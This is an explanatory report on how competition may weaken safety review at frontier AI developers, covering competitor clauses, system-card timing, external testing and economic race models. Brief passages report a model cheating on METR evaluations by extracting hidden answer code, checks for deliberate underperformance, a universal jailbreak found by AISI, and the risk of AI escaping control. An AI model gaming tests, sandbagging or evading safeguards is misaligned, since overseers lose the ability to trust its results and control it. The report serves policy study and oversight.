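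Even with perfect measurements, relaxing safeguards would often add real risk. The argument for relaxing them is strongest for deliberate misuse, because an attacker could use the rival's model instead. But Williams and colleagues doubt that attackers would always know about the rival's model or find it easy to switch. They also think an attacker would probably gain something from using both, since models with different strengths can do more damage together.

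The argument is much weaker for accidents. If a chatbot with 10 million users gives dangerous health advice, and one with 100 million users relaxes to the same standard, the number of people exposed rises from 10 million to as many as 110 million. The argument also fails for an AI system that escapes human control, because each poorly protected system adds to the risk. If two independent systems each have a 1% chance of escaping, the chance that at least one escapes is almost 2%.

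Other industries rarely lower their standards this way. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator that it could cut safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. European transport regulation does compare new systems with existing ones, but requires the new ones to be at least as safe.

### The case for allowing exceptions

Suppose a careful developer withholds a model while three rivals release similar ones without strong safeguards. Its customers can use the rivals' models instead, and so can anyone who wants to build a weapon. Withholding the model barely reduces the danger to the public, while the developer loses revenue for safety research and some of its influence over the industry.

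This argument is less convincing for a company well ahead of its rivals, which can delay a dangerous ability for everyone by holding back. That is why Anthropic kept its promise to wait when it has a clear lead. The argument is stronger for a company that already has rivals ahead of it, since it can't delay the ability for everyone. Even then, every developer can think of itself as the careful one whose influence is worth preserving, so all of them could use the argument to keep going.

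Williams and Freund think a pause would also have been a credible sign that Anthropic took the risks seriously, and could have pushed others to act. They don't expect the same response to a Risk Report in which the company calls the risk unacceptably high and then justifies releasing the model anyway. Still, they doubt Anthropic would ever have paused.

Partly for that reason, they defend the new policy as more honest. As they saw it, Anthropic could have kept its promise and either fallen behind or used the exception when the time came. The exception would have given the company an incentive to argue that its added risk was small even when it wasn't. They preferred Anthropic's decision to drop the promise, explain why and publish more about its risks. Both had also worked on GovAI's 2025 critique of marginal risk, so they already knew the dangers well.

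Anthropic has reportedly argued that strict promises can make safety testing less honest. If a company must pause whenever it finds that a model has crossed a threshold, everyone involved has a reason to conclude that the model falls just short.

These are good reasons to abandon a promise that a company won't keep, but they don't justify promising as little as Anthropic did. Williams and Freund suggest that it could have guaranteed a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, or required the board to approve the release of its most capable models. Neither would have depended on what rivals did. Williams and Freund also worry that other companies will copy Anthropic's weaker promises without the extra reporting.

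### Lighter review for similar models

Companies also give a lighter review to some models that resemble ones they have already fully reviewed. They don't cite rivals as a reason, but the lighter review is most useful to a company that releases models often.

Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI may run "lighter-touch" tests when it releases an updated model, to find out whether it needs more safeguards or a new safety report. Every six months it also decides whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary in any of these cases:

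- The model's abilities haven't materially changed since the last update.
- OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month.
- The model counts as "similarly safe or safer" under an appendix to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which sets out how developers can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act.

The EU code also makes allowances for models that resemble safe ones. The appendix is less open to abuse if a developer must compare the new model with one of its own that has had a full review, because the developer can examine both. Comparing the new model with a competitor's would raise the same measurement problems as a competitor clause. Williams and colleagues found that the code appears to allow comparisons with other developers' open models when a company decides how well to protect its own model from theft. They found it less clear whether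 a company may use competitors' models to judge safety risks.

Anthropic likewise expects to analyse similar models together in its Risk Reports. Between reports, it promises to analyse a newly released model separately only if that model is significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already publicly analysed.

A company that compares each new model only with its last release could miss a large change that builds up gradually. If each version scores 5% higher than the one before on a test of dangerous ability, no version looks very different from its predecessor, but after ten updates the score is 63% higher than at the start. Anthropic and OpenAI avoid this problem on paper, because Anthropic compares a new model with those it has analysed and OpenAI looks at changes since its last report. The weak point is that the companies themselves decide what counts as "significantly"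 more capable or a "material" change.

OpenAI's one-month exemption makes sense if the new model launches on time with its own report. If the launch slips, or many people keep using the older model, the old report may stay out of date for longer than the exemption was meant to allow.

A light review also needs tests that show when a model requires a full one. For this, OpenAI uses the automated tests it adopted to keep up with more frequent releases. It can therefore release a model that stays below the preset scores without an expert probing it by hand for the dangers the tests cover.

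By February 2026, Anthropic's models passed most of the biology tests that it could run quickly and easily, so it could no longer use those tests to argue that the risk was low. Passing them didn't prove that the risk was high either. The company supported a longer laboratory trial, but the results were also ambiguous, and it noted that more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic applied stronger safeguards while it remained unsure. But frequent releases can make review less informative even if a company follows all its own rules, because slow, careful studies describe an older model.

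Lighter review is a loophole if nobody checks the models it clears. OpenAI could sometimes do a deep dive on one of those models and publish the findings, so that outsiders could judge whether it was choosing the right models for lighter review.

### Whether any company has used a clause

A competitor clause allows a company to lower its safeguards, but it isn't evidence that the company has done so. Neither of GovAI's two analyses reports a company using such a clause to lower its safeguards. Anthropic kept a statement in its July 2026 policy that the situation it feared hadn't arisen, which suggests that it never used its old exception. OpenAI has promised to tell the public if it uses its clause.

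OpenAI may already have come close to the situation the clause was written for. On August 7, 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it couldn't rule out "Critical" ability in cyberattacks for Astra, a model it was preparing to release. At that level, its framework requires it to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Under the clause, OpenAI could consider relaxing its requirements if a rival had an equally capable model with weaker protections. Announcing that a model may be dangerous doesn't invoke the clause, which would require OpenAI to acknowledge that it was changing its safeguards because of another developer.

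The terms at Meta, Microsoft and Amazon are harder to track because they are part of ordinary model assessments, and the passages GovAI quotes don't require a public notice. If Meta cleared a dangerous model because a rival already offered something similar, outsiders might be unable to tell that decision from a finding that the model was harmless.

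## What release dates and safety reports show

Companies announce their releases, date their system cards and sometimes let external testers publish their findings. Outsiders can use these records to measure four things without relying on insiders:

- the days between a release and its system card, when people can use the model but can't yet read about its dangers
- the days of access that external testers get
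- the gaps between releases, since a company that releases often has less time for each review unless it hires more reviewers or overlaps the work
- the share of promised tests that the company reports

The last is the hardest to measure because developers have mostly promised to publish certain kinds of information without specifying how much. At the White House in July 2023, Google and other companies agreed to publish reports covering safety evaluations, important limitations, effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing. The agreement set no minimum number of tests, so a company could meet it by running three or 300.

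### Late and missing cards in 2025

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a system card. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, wrote that this appeared to break the White House promise and similar promises Google made to the G7 countries in 2023 and at a summit in Seoul in 2024. The White House promise covered major public releases more powerful than the existing state of the art. It would be hard for Google to argue that the model was exempt, since it was advertising that Gemini led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". On April 2, a spokesperson said that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming".

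Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) is dated April 16, about three weeks after the model's March release. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) quotes an AI governance expert who called the card "meager" and "worrisome". In the card, Google said it would publish a detailed technical report only after the 2.5 models became generally available. Google regarded the March release as a preview, so the full report wasn't late by the company's own timetable, but the public was already using the model.

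A longer report appeared in late June. Fortune (2025) reported that in August, British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of a breach of trust over the delay. Google replied that outside testers had checked Gemini 2.5, including the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. When Fortune asked in April whether Google had submitted the model to British or American government testers, Google didn't answer.

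Transformer argued that, without a model card, outsiders could not tell whether Google had done any safety tests. Google's statements make it likely that it had done some, but for three weeks nobody outside the company could judge how good they were. A company has less reason to test well if it doesn't expect anyone to check its tests soon.

Kevin Bankston, who advises the Center for Democracy and Technology on AI, blamed such failures on the companies' "competitive rush to dominate the field." Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute also thought the pressure to be first had grown. Both were interpreting events from outside the companies. Nolan and Kahn mention another possible cause, the Trump administration's signal that it would regulate AI more lightly than its predecessor had. A company might put less effort into its safety reports for that reason even if competition had not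 increased.

OpenAI also released Deep Research, a research tool, in early 2025, weeks before publishing its system card. On April 14 it released GPT-4.1 without a system card. A spokesperson said the company wouldn't publish one because it didn't consider GPT-4.1 a "frontier model", according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025).

GPT-4.1 is a weaker example of a broken promise than Gemini 2.5 Pro, because the White House pledge didn't cover models below the state of the art. But OpenAI itself decided that GPT-4.1 was below that level, and it also said that GPT-4.1 beat some of its existing models on certain tests, particularly in programming. A model that is unremarkable overall can still be better than its predecessors at something dangerous, and programming skill is useful for hacking. OpenAI could have published a short safety report explaining which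 dangers it had checked and why it thought the rest didn't need checking.

### Releases in 2026

Safety reports for some important releases in 2026 came out more promptly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is dated September 3, the day the company launched the model. OpenAI first gave the model to a limited group of organisations, and paying ChatGPT users were to get it "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Most users could therefore read the card before they could use the model. The card includes sections on tests by the UK's AISI and by Apollo Research, an outside safety laboratory.

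OpenAI revised the card six days later. It explained which alignment tests (checks on whether a model behaves as its developer intends) it had built after training, and added that seeing no failures "does not establish reliability across settings". OpenAI had published the original card on time, but with fewer warnings about how far to trust its results.

In April 2026, Anthropic published a full card for Claude Mythos Preview even though it had decided not to release the model generally. So not every powerful model goes three weeks without a card, as Gemini 2.5 Pro did. But a few prominent launches are not a complete record, and the new legal duties in California and Europe may have encouraged companies to publish on time.

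A complete record would need the date each card first appeared. Google DeepMind's public list, *Model cards*, gives only one date per card, which may be when Google published it or when it last updated it. The date for Gemini 2.5 Pro is June 27, 2025, so someone using the list to calculate the delay between the model's release and its card would get about three months instead of three weeks. OpenAI's change log avoids this problem by including both the original date and the revisions.

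OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on November 17, 75 days after the Astra card. At that pace, a developer would have to run several reviews at once to give each model the six months that some testers reportedly had for GPT-4, though a modest update may not need that long.

### How long external testers get

Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI, ten business days of access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before releasing the model in September 2026 (METR, 2026). This is one of the few published figures for how long an outside tester had access to a recent model. METR was assessing how well the model could do AI research.

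The ten business days, the six months for GPT-4, and the "days" that OpenAI reportedly gave testers in 2025 don't form a trend, because they describe different testers looking for different dangers. To find a trend, researchers would need the same tester to publish its access time for every model it examines.

METR also relied mainly on evidence other than its own tests, which covered a few tasks. Anthropic gave it the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and let METR interview an employee who studies the company's AI research abilities. In its card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic wrote that "external testing" by METR was consistent with its own conclusion about AI research. A reader could easily take that to mean an independent test had reached the same conclusion, but much of METR's evidence came from Anthropic.

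Testers' access to a model may matter more than how long they have to test it. For GPT-5.6 Sol, released in June 2026, OpenAI gave METR both the final checkpoint and a version without its usual guardrails, and let it read the model's unedited reasoning, according to METR (2026). Access to the final checkpoint avoids one of the shortcuts that former OpenAI staff criticised in 2025. But the model tried to cheat more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's ability therefore depended heavily on how METR treated those attempts, and a longer test wouldn't have solved that problem. OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve METR's summary before publication.

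More days of testing wouldn't have helped much with Claude Mythos 5 either. METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model METR had tested could solve. METR couldn't establish the upper limit of the model's abilities because it didn't have enough harder tasks. The Decoder reported that METR's tests had already become unreliable for Claude Mythos Preview, because that model could handle tasks that take a person more than about 16 hours.

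Lack of access limited a test of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in spring 2026. AISI's experts needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a method of getting past a model's safeguards on many kinds of request. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that other outside testers had confirmed this. But AISI couldn't properly test the final safeguards, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). Transformer concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release. That is a little too strong if the other testers were independent, but they were part of OpenAI's own testing campaign, and it was AISI that had found the jailbreak.

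### Why dates can mislead

Automation can shorten a test without weakening it. When METR tested GPT-5, it used AI to review the model's reasoning, which would have taken people much longer. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the review caught many cases of cheating and helped METR judge that the model probably wasn't underperforming on purpose.

Developers can also start testing before training ends. Suppose one company tests a model for four weeks during training and one week afterwards, while another does all its testing in the three weeks after training. The first company does more testing, but someone who counts only the days after training will think it does less. Anthropic has described repeated tests of models in development, and its *Risk Report* (2026) for August covers a separate review before its employees use a new model. There are also no release dates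 for models that companies never release, even if their staff use them for months.

METR would rather assess a whole company from time to time than test one model just before its release. It tried this in early 2026 at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, using their most capable internal models and private information about how the companies used them. METR's *Progress Report March - June 2026* calls the approach "much more promising" for judging the risk that AI systems act against their developers' wishes. If more testers work this way, they could get fewer days before each launch even as their scrutiny improves.

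A company can also have a serious safety failure even when it publishes its cards on time. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons were off for 133 million chats with its contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic disclosed this in its August 2026 risk report. Comparing release dates with card dates could not have revealed the failure, because the tests are separate from the safeguards in daily use.

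System cards would be much more useful for judging whether testing was rushed if they gave the start and end dates of each important test, the checkpoint tested and the hours people spent testing. Readers could then tell a quick automated test from a rushed manual one.

### Delays in the EU and UK

GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* covers a much larger set of releases, though its subject is regulation. It compiles 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from June 2018 to May 2026. It identifies models that reached the EU or UK later than the United States, or never, and uses public sources to judge the most likely reason.

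Companies delayed or withheld 11% of the releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. That is about 41 and 26 releases, which add up to nearly all of the study's 68 cases, so a model affected in both places probably counts twice. Meta delayed or withheld releases most often, about 26% of its releases in the EU and 15% in the UK.

GovAI tentatively named regulation as the main cause in 56 of the 68 cases. Data protection law was the biggest obstacle, especially the rules on training models with personal data. Products that handled images, sound or live video had more trouble than text products. In nine cases the main cause was something else, such as a shortage of computing power, poor support for local languages or a product that wasn't ready.

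Most of these delays therefore show that a legal check can hold up a launch even when rivals are competing for the same customers, not that companies took extra time to look for dangerous abilities. Waiting was easier than it would be for a worldwide launch, however, because the companies could still sell the product in the United States.

The delays rarely kept Europeans from the best model available. The UK never waited for the model that ranked highest at the time on an index of AI ability. The EU waited 71 days for the web version of Claude 3 Opus, but developers there could build on it from the start. GovAI found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had caused delays, though the Act's rules for general-purpose models applied only during the last ten months of the study and weren't yet enforceable.

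Delays became less common over time, and the researchers found none among models publicly released in the first five months of 2026. They suggest that companies had become better at complying with the law and that regulators had made the rules clearer. Stronger competition could have had the same effect by making it more expensive to stay out of a large market, and release dates aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

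The study also can't show whether companies tested their models less before their first release. A developer that cut its review from six months to a week would have no delay in this dataset if it released the model in all three places on the same day.

### What METR found in Anthropic's August report

A safety report can come out on time and still give readers the wrong impression. Anthropic published a risk report on August 14, 2026, covering the period to July 15. In it, the company said that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two.

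METR read a private version that was less certain than the public report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes Anthropic's central estimate in that version as just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In effect, the public report understated how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating, though its literal claim may have been true.

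The difference matters because Anthropic's policy has a threshold at a twofold speedup. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company meets this threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, if AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic's two remaining promises to delay development both concern models that could dramatically speed up AI research. A reader of the public report would have thought the company had not yet met the threshold.

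METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But METR thought those models had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold. In a separate assessment, most of the METR team judged that by October Anthropic was improving its models on clearly defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the team wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or three times. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. On November 10, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

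METR's correction came 83 days after the original report, by which time Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1. It took that long partly because METR examined the evidence closely, with access to Anthropic's data and staff from August 12 to October 29. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the same report for METR more quickly, finishing *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on October 20. They called their review "relatively lightweight" because they had seen only the internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing.

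For the November assessment, by contrast, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It wanted to withhold confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). This is a documented case of a developer limiting what the public can check because of its rivals. The motive may not be purely commercial, because information that speeds up other companies could also make the technology more dangerous. METR saw the evidence, so the redactions didn't weaken its own review, but everyone else has to take more of it on trust.

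### The 40 to 60% figure

People often say that competition has cut safety testing time by 40 to 60%, and sometimes by 70 to 80%. These figures would be useful evidence if they were sound. *Racing Dynamics*, a page on an AI safety wiki, gives both. It presents the lower one as a quotation from RAND, saying that competitive pressure has shortened evaluation "by 40-60% across major AI labs since 2023".

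The page doesn't identify a RAND study that measured this. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND work, is described there as a formal analysis of the choices facing developers. The other two RAND sources it lists are an analysis of competition between the United States and China and a collection of research on AI governance. The page doesn't say that any of the three timed safety tests, or at which companies. There is no good reason to credit RAND with the figure unless someone finds the study it came from.

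The larger reductions appear in a table that compares 2020–2022 with 2023–2024:

| Activity | Weeks before ChatGPT | Weeks after ChatGPT | Reduction given |
|---|---|---|---|
| First safety evaluation | 12 to 16 | 4 to 6 | 68 to 70% |
| Red-teaming | 8 to 12 | 2 to 4 | 75 to 80% |
| Alignment tests | 20 to 24 | 6 to 8 | 68 to 75% |
| Review by outsiders | 6 to 8 | 1 to 2 | 80 to 87% |

The wiki cites an "existing knowledge base page", meaning another of its own pages, as the source for the table. It doesn't name any companies or models, or the people who supplied the times, although the text calls the times "internal lab data".

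The table's percentages don't match its weeks either. It lists a cut of 68 to 70%, but going from 12 weeks to four is a 67% cut, and going from 16 to six is 62.5%. For red-teaming it lists 75 to 80%, but going from eight weeks to two is a 75% cut, and going from 12 to four is 67%.

RAND's estimate contradicts the table's figures, although the page claims it "corroborates" the table. RAND's estimated reduction of 40 to 60% is smaller than every reduction in the table. If testing used to take 100 days, it would now take 40 to 60 days by RAND's estimate and at most 32 by the table.

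Testing time may well have fallen at some companies, and the Financial Times report on OpenAI is much better evidence of that because it names the company and compares actual models. But one company's experience doesn't give an industry average. To calculate that average, researchers would need test dates from several developers, for similar models and the same kinds of test, from before and after November 2022.

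## Why competition could weaken review: incentives and economic models

Economists use models to study when a company would gain by cutting its review, and why rivals might all do so even if they would be better off agreeing not to. They can use these models to work out what would have to be true for competition to cause weaker review, but not to establish what happened at any particular company.

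### What a company gains by hurrying

The most obvious reward is first-mover advantage. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) describes several ways an early release could bring a lasting gain. Users' questions and corrections help the company improve its model, which attracts more users. A company with better models can also use them to program the next one faster. Customers who have built their work around one company's assistant lose time and personal settings if they switch. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adds that leaders attract the best staff and can set standards for the industry.

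A company may also hurry to protect a business it already has, as Google did with search after ChatGPT came out. Investors add to the pressure. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reported in September that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations in the trillions of dollars, and needed to keep releasing better models to justify them. Anthropic has committed to spend $895.4 billion on computing and infrastructure, including $70 billion within 12 months, according to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). That $70 billion is more than twice its revenue for the first nine months of 2026. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company had also returned to an operating loss. A company in this position has a reason to release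 quickly even when its rivals do nothing, so some of the pressure that people attribute to competition may come from the company's own financial commitments.

Staff can leave for faster rivals, though nobody has shown that this is why several senior researchers left Google in 2026. A company that hurries can also lose staff. Choi and colleagues note that Anthropic's founders were OpenAI employees who were unhappy with how OpenAI handled safety.

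Finally, other people bear most of the harm from a serious failure. Jones (2025) notes in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* that American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. For about 340 million Americans, that comes to $34 trillion. No AI company could pay such a sum, and because a company can't lose more than it owns, any damage beyond that amount costs it nothing extra.

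Ordinary faults are different because customers notice them. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that fierce competition should make companies spend heavily on preventing many types of accident, since a safer product is often a better one, but it predicts that they will neglect rare catastrophes. Competition could therefore improve a company's checks for whether its model gives false answers while weakening its checks for whether the model helps with weapons.

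### A worked example

Suppose companies A and B are about to release similar chatbots and will share profits of 100. If both do a full review, or both cut it short, they release at the same time and get 50 each. If only one cuts its review short, it releases first and gets 80, leaving 20 for the other. The chance of a serious incident is 5% after a full review and 15% after a short one, and an incident costs the company responsible 100. These numbers are invented.

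On average, incidents cost a company 5 after a full review and 15 after a short one. Subtracting those costs gives the following results:

| | B does a full review | B cuts its review |
|---|---|---|
| **A does a full review** | A gets 45, B gets 45 | A gets 15, B gets 65 |
| **A cuts its review** | A gets 65, B gets 15 | A gets 35, B gets 35 |

Whatever B does, A makes 20 more by cutting its review. The same is true of B, so both cut, and each ends up with 35 instead of 45. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Both release at the same time, so neither company gains the head start it wanted. They still share profits of 100 but have three times as many incidents.

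The reason is easy to see if we separate A's gain from its added cost. Cutting review raises A's share of the profits by 30, either from 50 to 80 or from 20 to 50. It also raises the chance of an incident by 10 percentage points, and 10% of 100 is 10. In general, cutting review pays when:

*market gain > added chance of an incident × the company's own loss from an incident*

A larger loss can reverse the result. If an incident costs the company 400, cutting review adds a cost of 40, which is more than the gain of 30. Each company then gets 30 if both do a full review, while a company that cuts alone gets 20. A smaller first-mover advantage can also reverse the result. With a split of 55/45, cutting gains 5 and still costs 10, so each company gets 45 if both do a full review, and a company that cuts alone gets 40. The result reverses when the loss is above 300 or the split is closer than 60/40.

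The rule counts only the company's own loss. If each incident also costs the public 1,000, every decision to cut review costs the public 100 on average, but A's calculation doesn't change.

Not everyone accepts that real payoffs look like this. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that people may overestimate the benefits of racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. It also argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race too, whereas in the table A's choice has no effect on B's.

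Two companies that compete over many models could both keep up full review without any agreement, if they care enough about later models. Suppose each fully reviews every new model until the other cuts a review, and then cuts its own reviews from then on. A company that cuts first gains 20 on that model but loses 10 on every later one, so it is behind after three more models. But each company has to notice when the other cuts a review, and outsiders rarely know how long a company spent on testing.

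Fudenberg and Koh study a more elaborate version in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026). Two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady rate. If AI gets ahead of safety research, it may cause a disaster that ends both firms' profits. The firms race when the risk is low and hold back out of self-interest when it is high. In between, they may do either, depending on what each expects of the other. This fits the rule, because disaster deters them only through the profits they would lose. Fudenberg and Koh also found that firms are less likely to hold back if they can hide new abilities until release, since a firm can then build a bigger lead before its rival reacts.

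### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of this problem that economists still cite. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. The model assigns each team a random skill level between 0 and some maximum. Each team then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. A less skilled team can therefore win by being less careful.

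The winner's safety level is also the chance that its AI works, so a safety level of 0.8 means a 20% chance of disaster. Teams value their own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. How they value a rival's success depends on what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

If no team knows its own skill or anyone else's, each chooses the same safety level:

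*safety = maximum skill ÷ (enmity × number of teams)*, up to a limit of 1

With a maximum skill of 1 and full enmity, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the chance is 80%. If the two teams halve their enmity, they choose complete safety. Raising the maximum skill also lowers the risk, because differences in skill then matter more to who wins and a team gains less by being careless.

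Enmity is like the market gain in the worked example, because both measure how much a company minds losing to its rival. The maximum skill determines how much of a lead a team can gain by cutting safety.

Armstrong and colleagues' most surprising result is that information about skill makes the race more dangerous. With two teams, full enmity and a maximum skill of 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% when each team learns its own skill, and it is also 67% when both teams know each other's skill as well. A team that knows it is weak takes big risks to catch up, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. Adding teams makes the race safer in one case, when each team knows only its own skill and skill matters a great deal. Only weak teams then take large risks, and a weak team seldom wins against many others.

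Fudenberg and Koh reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Armstrong about secrecy, because their firms can watch each other and respond, while Armstrong's teams choose their safety level only once. Real developers can do some of both. They might do best to publish how carefully they tested a model, so rivals can see that they haven't cut corners, without revealing how close their next model is to taking the lead.

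Armstrong and colleagues model a single race in which the winner takes everything. That may suit a race to build one world-changing system, but it fits chatbots poorly, because companies release new versions every few months and the second company to launch still finds customers. The model therefore probably exaggerates the pressure on an ordinary product launch.

### More companies, more effort on speed

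In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) ask how the number of companies matters in the race to AGI. In their model, each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves its chance of reaching AGI first, while safety makes a catastrophe less likely but delays AGI.

If more firms share the same total resources, the industry spends more of them on speed and less on safety. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe. Dziuda told the University of Chicago's public policy school, "The more firms you have, the riskier the race becomes" (UChicago Harris, 2026). By this reasoning, merging four companies into two could improve safety without adding any staff or chips, although it might raise prices for customers.

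Once enough firms are competing, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. To take an invented example, suppose AGI has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe in which every firm loses 300, whoever built it. Otherwise, the winner gets 100. Even a firm certain to win would lose 20 on average (70 minus 90). But if a rival is going to build AGI anyway, a firm loses 90 on average by staying out and only 55 by joining with an even chance of winning. So both firms join, though both would prefer that nobody built AGI.

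A firm faces the same average loss of 90 from the catastrophe whether it joins or stays out, so the catastrophe doesn't deter it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that a catastrophe shared by all rivals doesn't affect any one firm's decision to join the AGI race. This is true only if joining leaves the risk unchanged. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, racing raises the risk, so fear of a shared catastrophe can hold firms back.

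According to UChicago Harris, the model may explain why some AI executives warn of disaster while investing billions in the technology. It could also explain why they ask for regulation, since a firm that wants to be more careful but fears losing to rivals benefits from a rule that binds everyone.

Other remedies have mixed results in the model. When only a few firms compete, giving each more resources can improve safety because they can put more into both safety and speed. Restricting their access to chips could therefore reduce safety. In a more crowded market, extra resources make catastrophe more likely.

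UChicago Harris also reports that if one company can convincingly commit to slower, safer development, its competitors should slow down too. But in Gan's (2026) model, from *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, rivals slow down in response to a small act of restraint only if the prize is large compared with what each company would be worth without it. If the prize is smaller, they speed up.

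Gan agrees that more companies usually mean more risk. In Gan's starting scenario, three competing companies have a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance falls to 53% with two companies and rises to 81% with four or five. The 75% is a judgment by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so these figures are useful for comparing markets but don't estimate the actual danger.

### Releasing too early, or letting a rival go first

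Choi and colleagues' model comes closest to describing a decision about skipping review. Each of two companies can release a product immediately, or spend the first of two periods testing it and then decide whether to release it. A safe product earns 1 per period for a company that has the market to itself, while an unsafe one causes an incident that costs the company money. Testing never fails a safe product but may miss an unsafe one. Releasing a product always reveals whether it is safe, and the company can then withdraw it. If the first company to release has a safe product, it keeps more than half the market after its rival enters.

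To see how this works, suppose each product has a 55% chance of being unsafe, and an incident costs 1. Testing catches every fault, and the two products are so alike that both are safe or both are unsafe. A company that releases now loses 0.10 on average in the first period, because it has a 45% chance of gaining 1 and a 55% chance of losing 1. The companies would do best, taken together, to test first. Whether they do so depends on the first-mover advantage:

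- **With an 80/20 split,** the first company gains an extra 30% of the later market if its product is safe. That is worth 0.135 on average, which is more than the 0.10 it loses at first. Both companies release without testing.
- **With a 70/30 split,** the gain is only 0.09, so neither wants to go first. But if A expects B to release early, A will too. It avoids falling behind, and because the companies share the market, it bears only half of the first-period loss.
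- **With a 60/40 split,** the gain is 0.045, which doesn't cover even half the loss. Both companies test.

Choi and colleagues call the second case a race driven by "fear of missing out". A rumour could start it, since each company would be happy to wait if it believed the other would too. If regulators or the companies themselves could make each company confident that the other would wait, nobody would need to be punished.

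Similar products make a race more likely. If the two products' faults were unrelated, the gain in the 80/20 case would fall from 0.135 to about 0.06, because the first company would be less likely to face a safe rival whose customers it could take in advance. Many AI systems rely on similar methods, and some share the same underlying model, so their faults may well be related.

Choi and colleagues also found that competition can have the opposite effect, with each company waiting for the other to take the risk of releasing first. This can happen when testing is unreliable and the products are alike, because a company can then learn more by watching its rival's release than by testing its own product. Google's caution before ChatGPT's release may be an example.

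Such waiting can reduce the companies' combined profits but still benefit the public. Choi and colleagues find that the public does best when neither company releases early, provided the possible harm is large enough and both periods matter equally.

Choi and colleagues assume that harm stops when a company withdraws its product. That is reasonable for a chatbot on the company's own servers, but not for an AI model that people have already downloaded. They also leave out how much each company spends on safety, so their analysis covers whether a company tests before release, but not whether it would do a worse test in the same time.

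### Whether the law changes the sum

The possibility of a fine raises the expected cost of cutting review by the size of the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. According to the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose AI up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must find that the company acted intentionally or negligently, and the fine must be proportionate. It can also fine a company for giving it misleading information or refusing it access to a model.

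Three percent of a year's turnover is about 11 days' revenue. For Anthropic, 3% of its revenue from the first nine months of 2026 would be about $1 billion. But because the law uses the previous year's turnover, the limit for a fast-growing company is much lower than 3% of its current revenue. AP reported that Anthropic's revenue had grown thirteenfold, so 3% of its revenue for the same months of 2025 would be less than $80 million.

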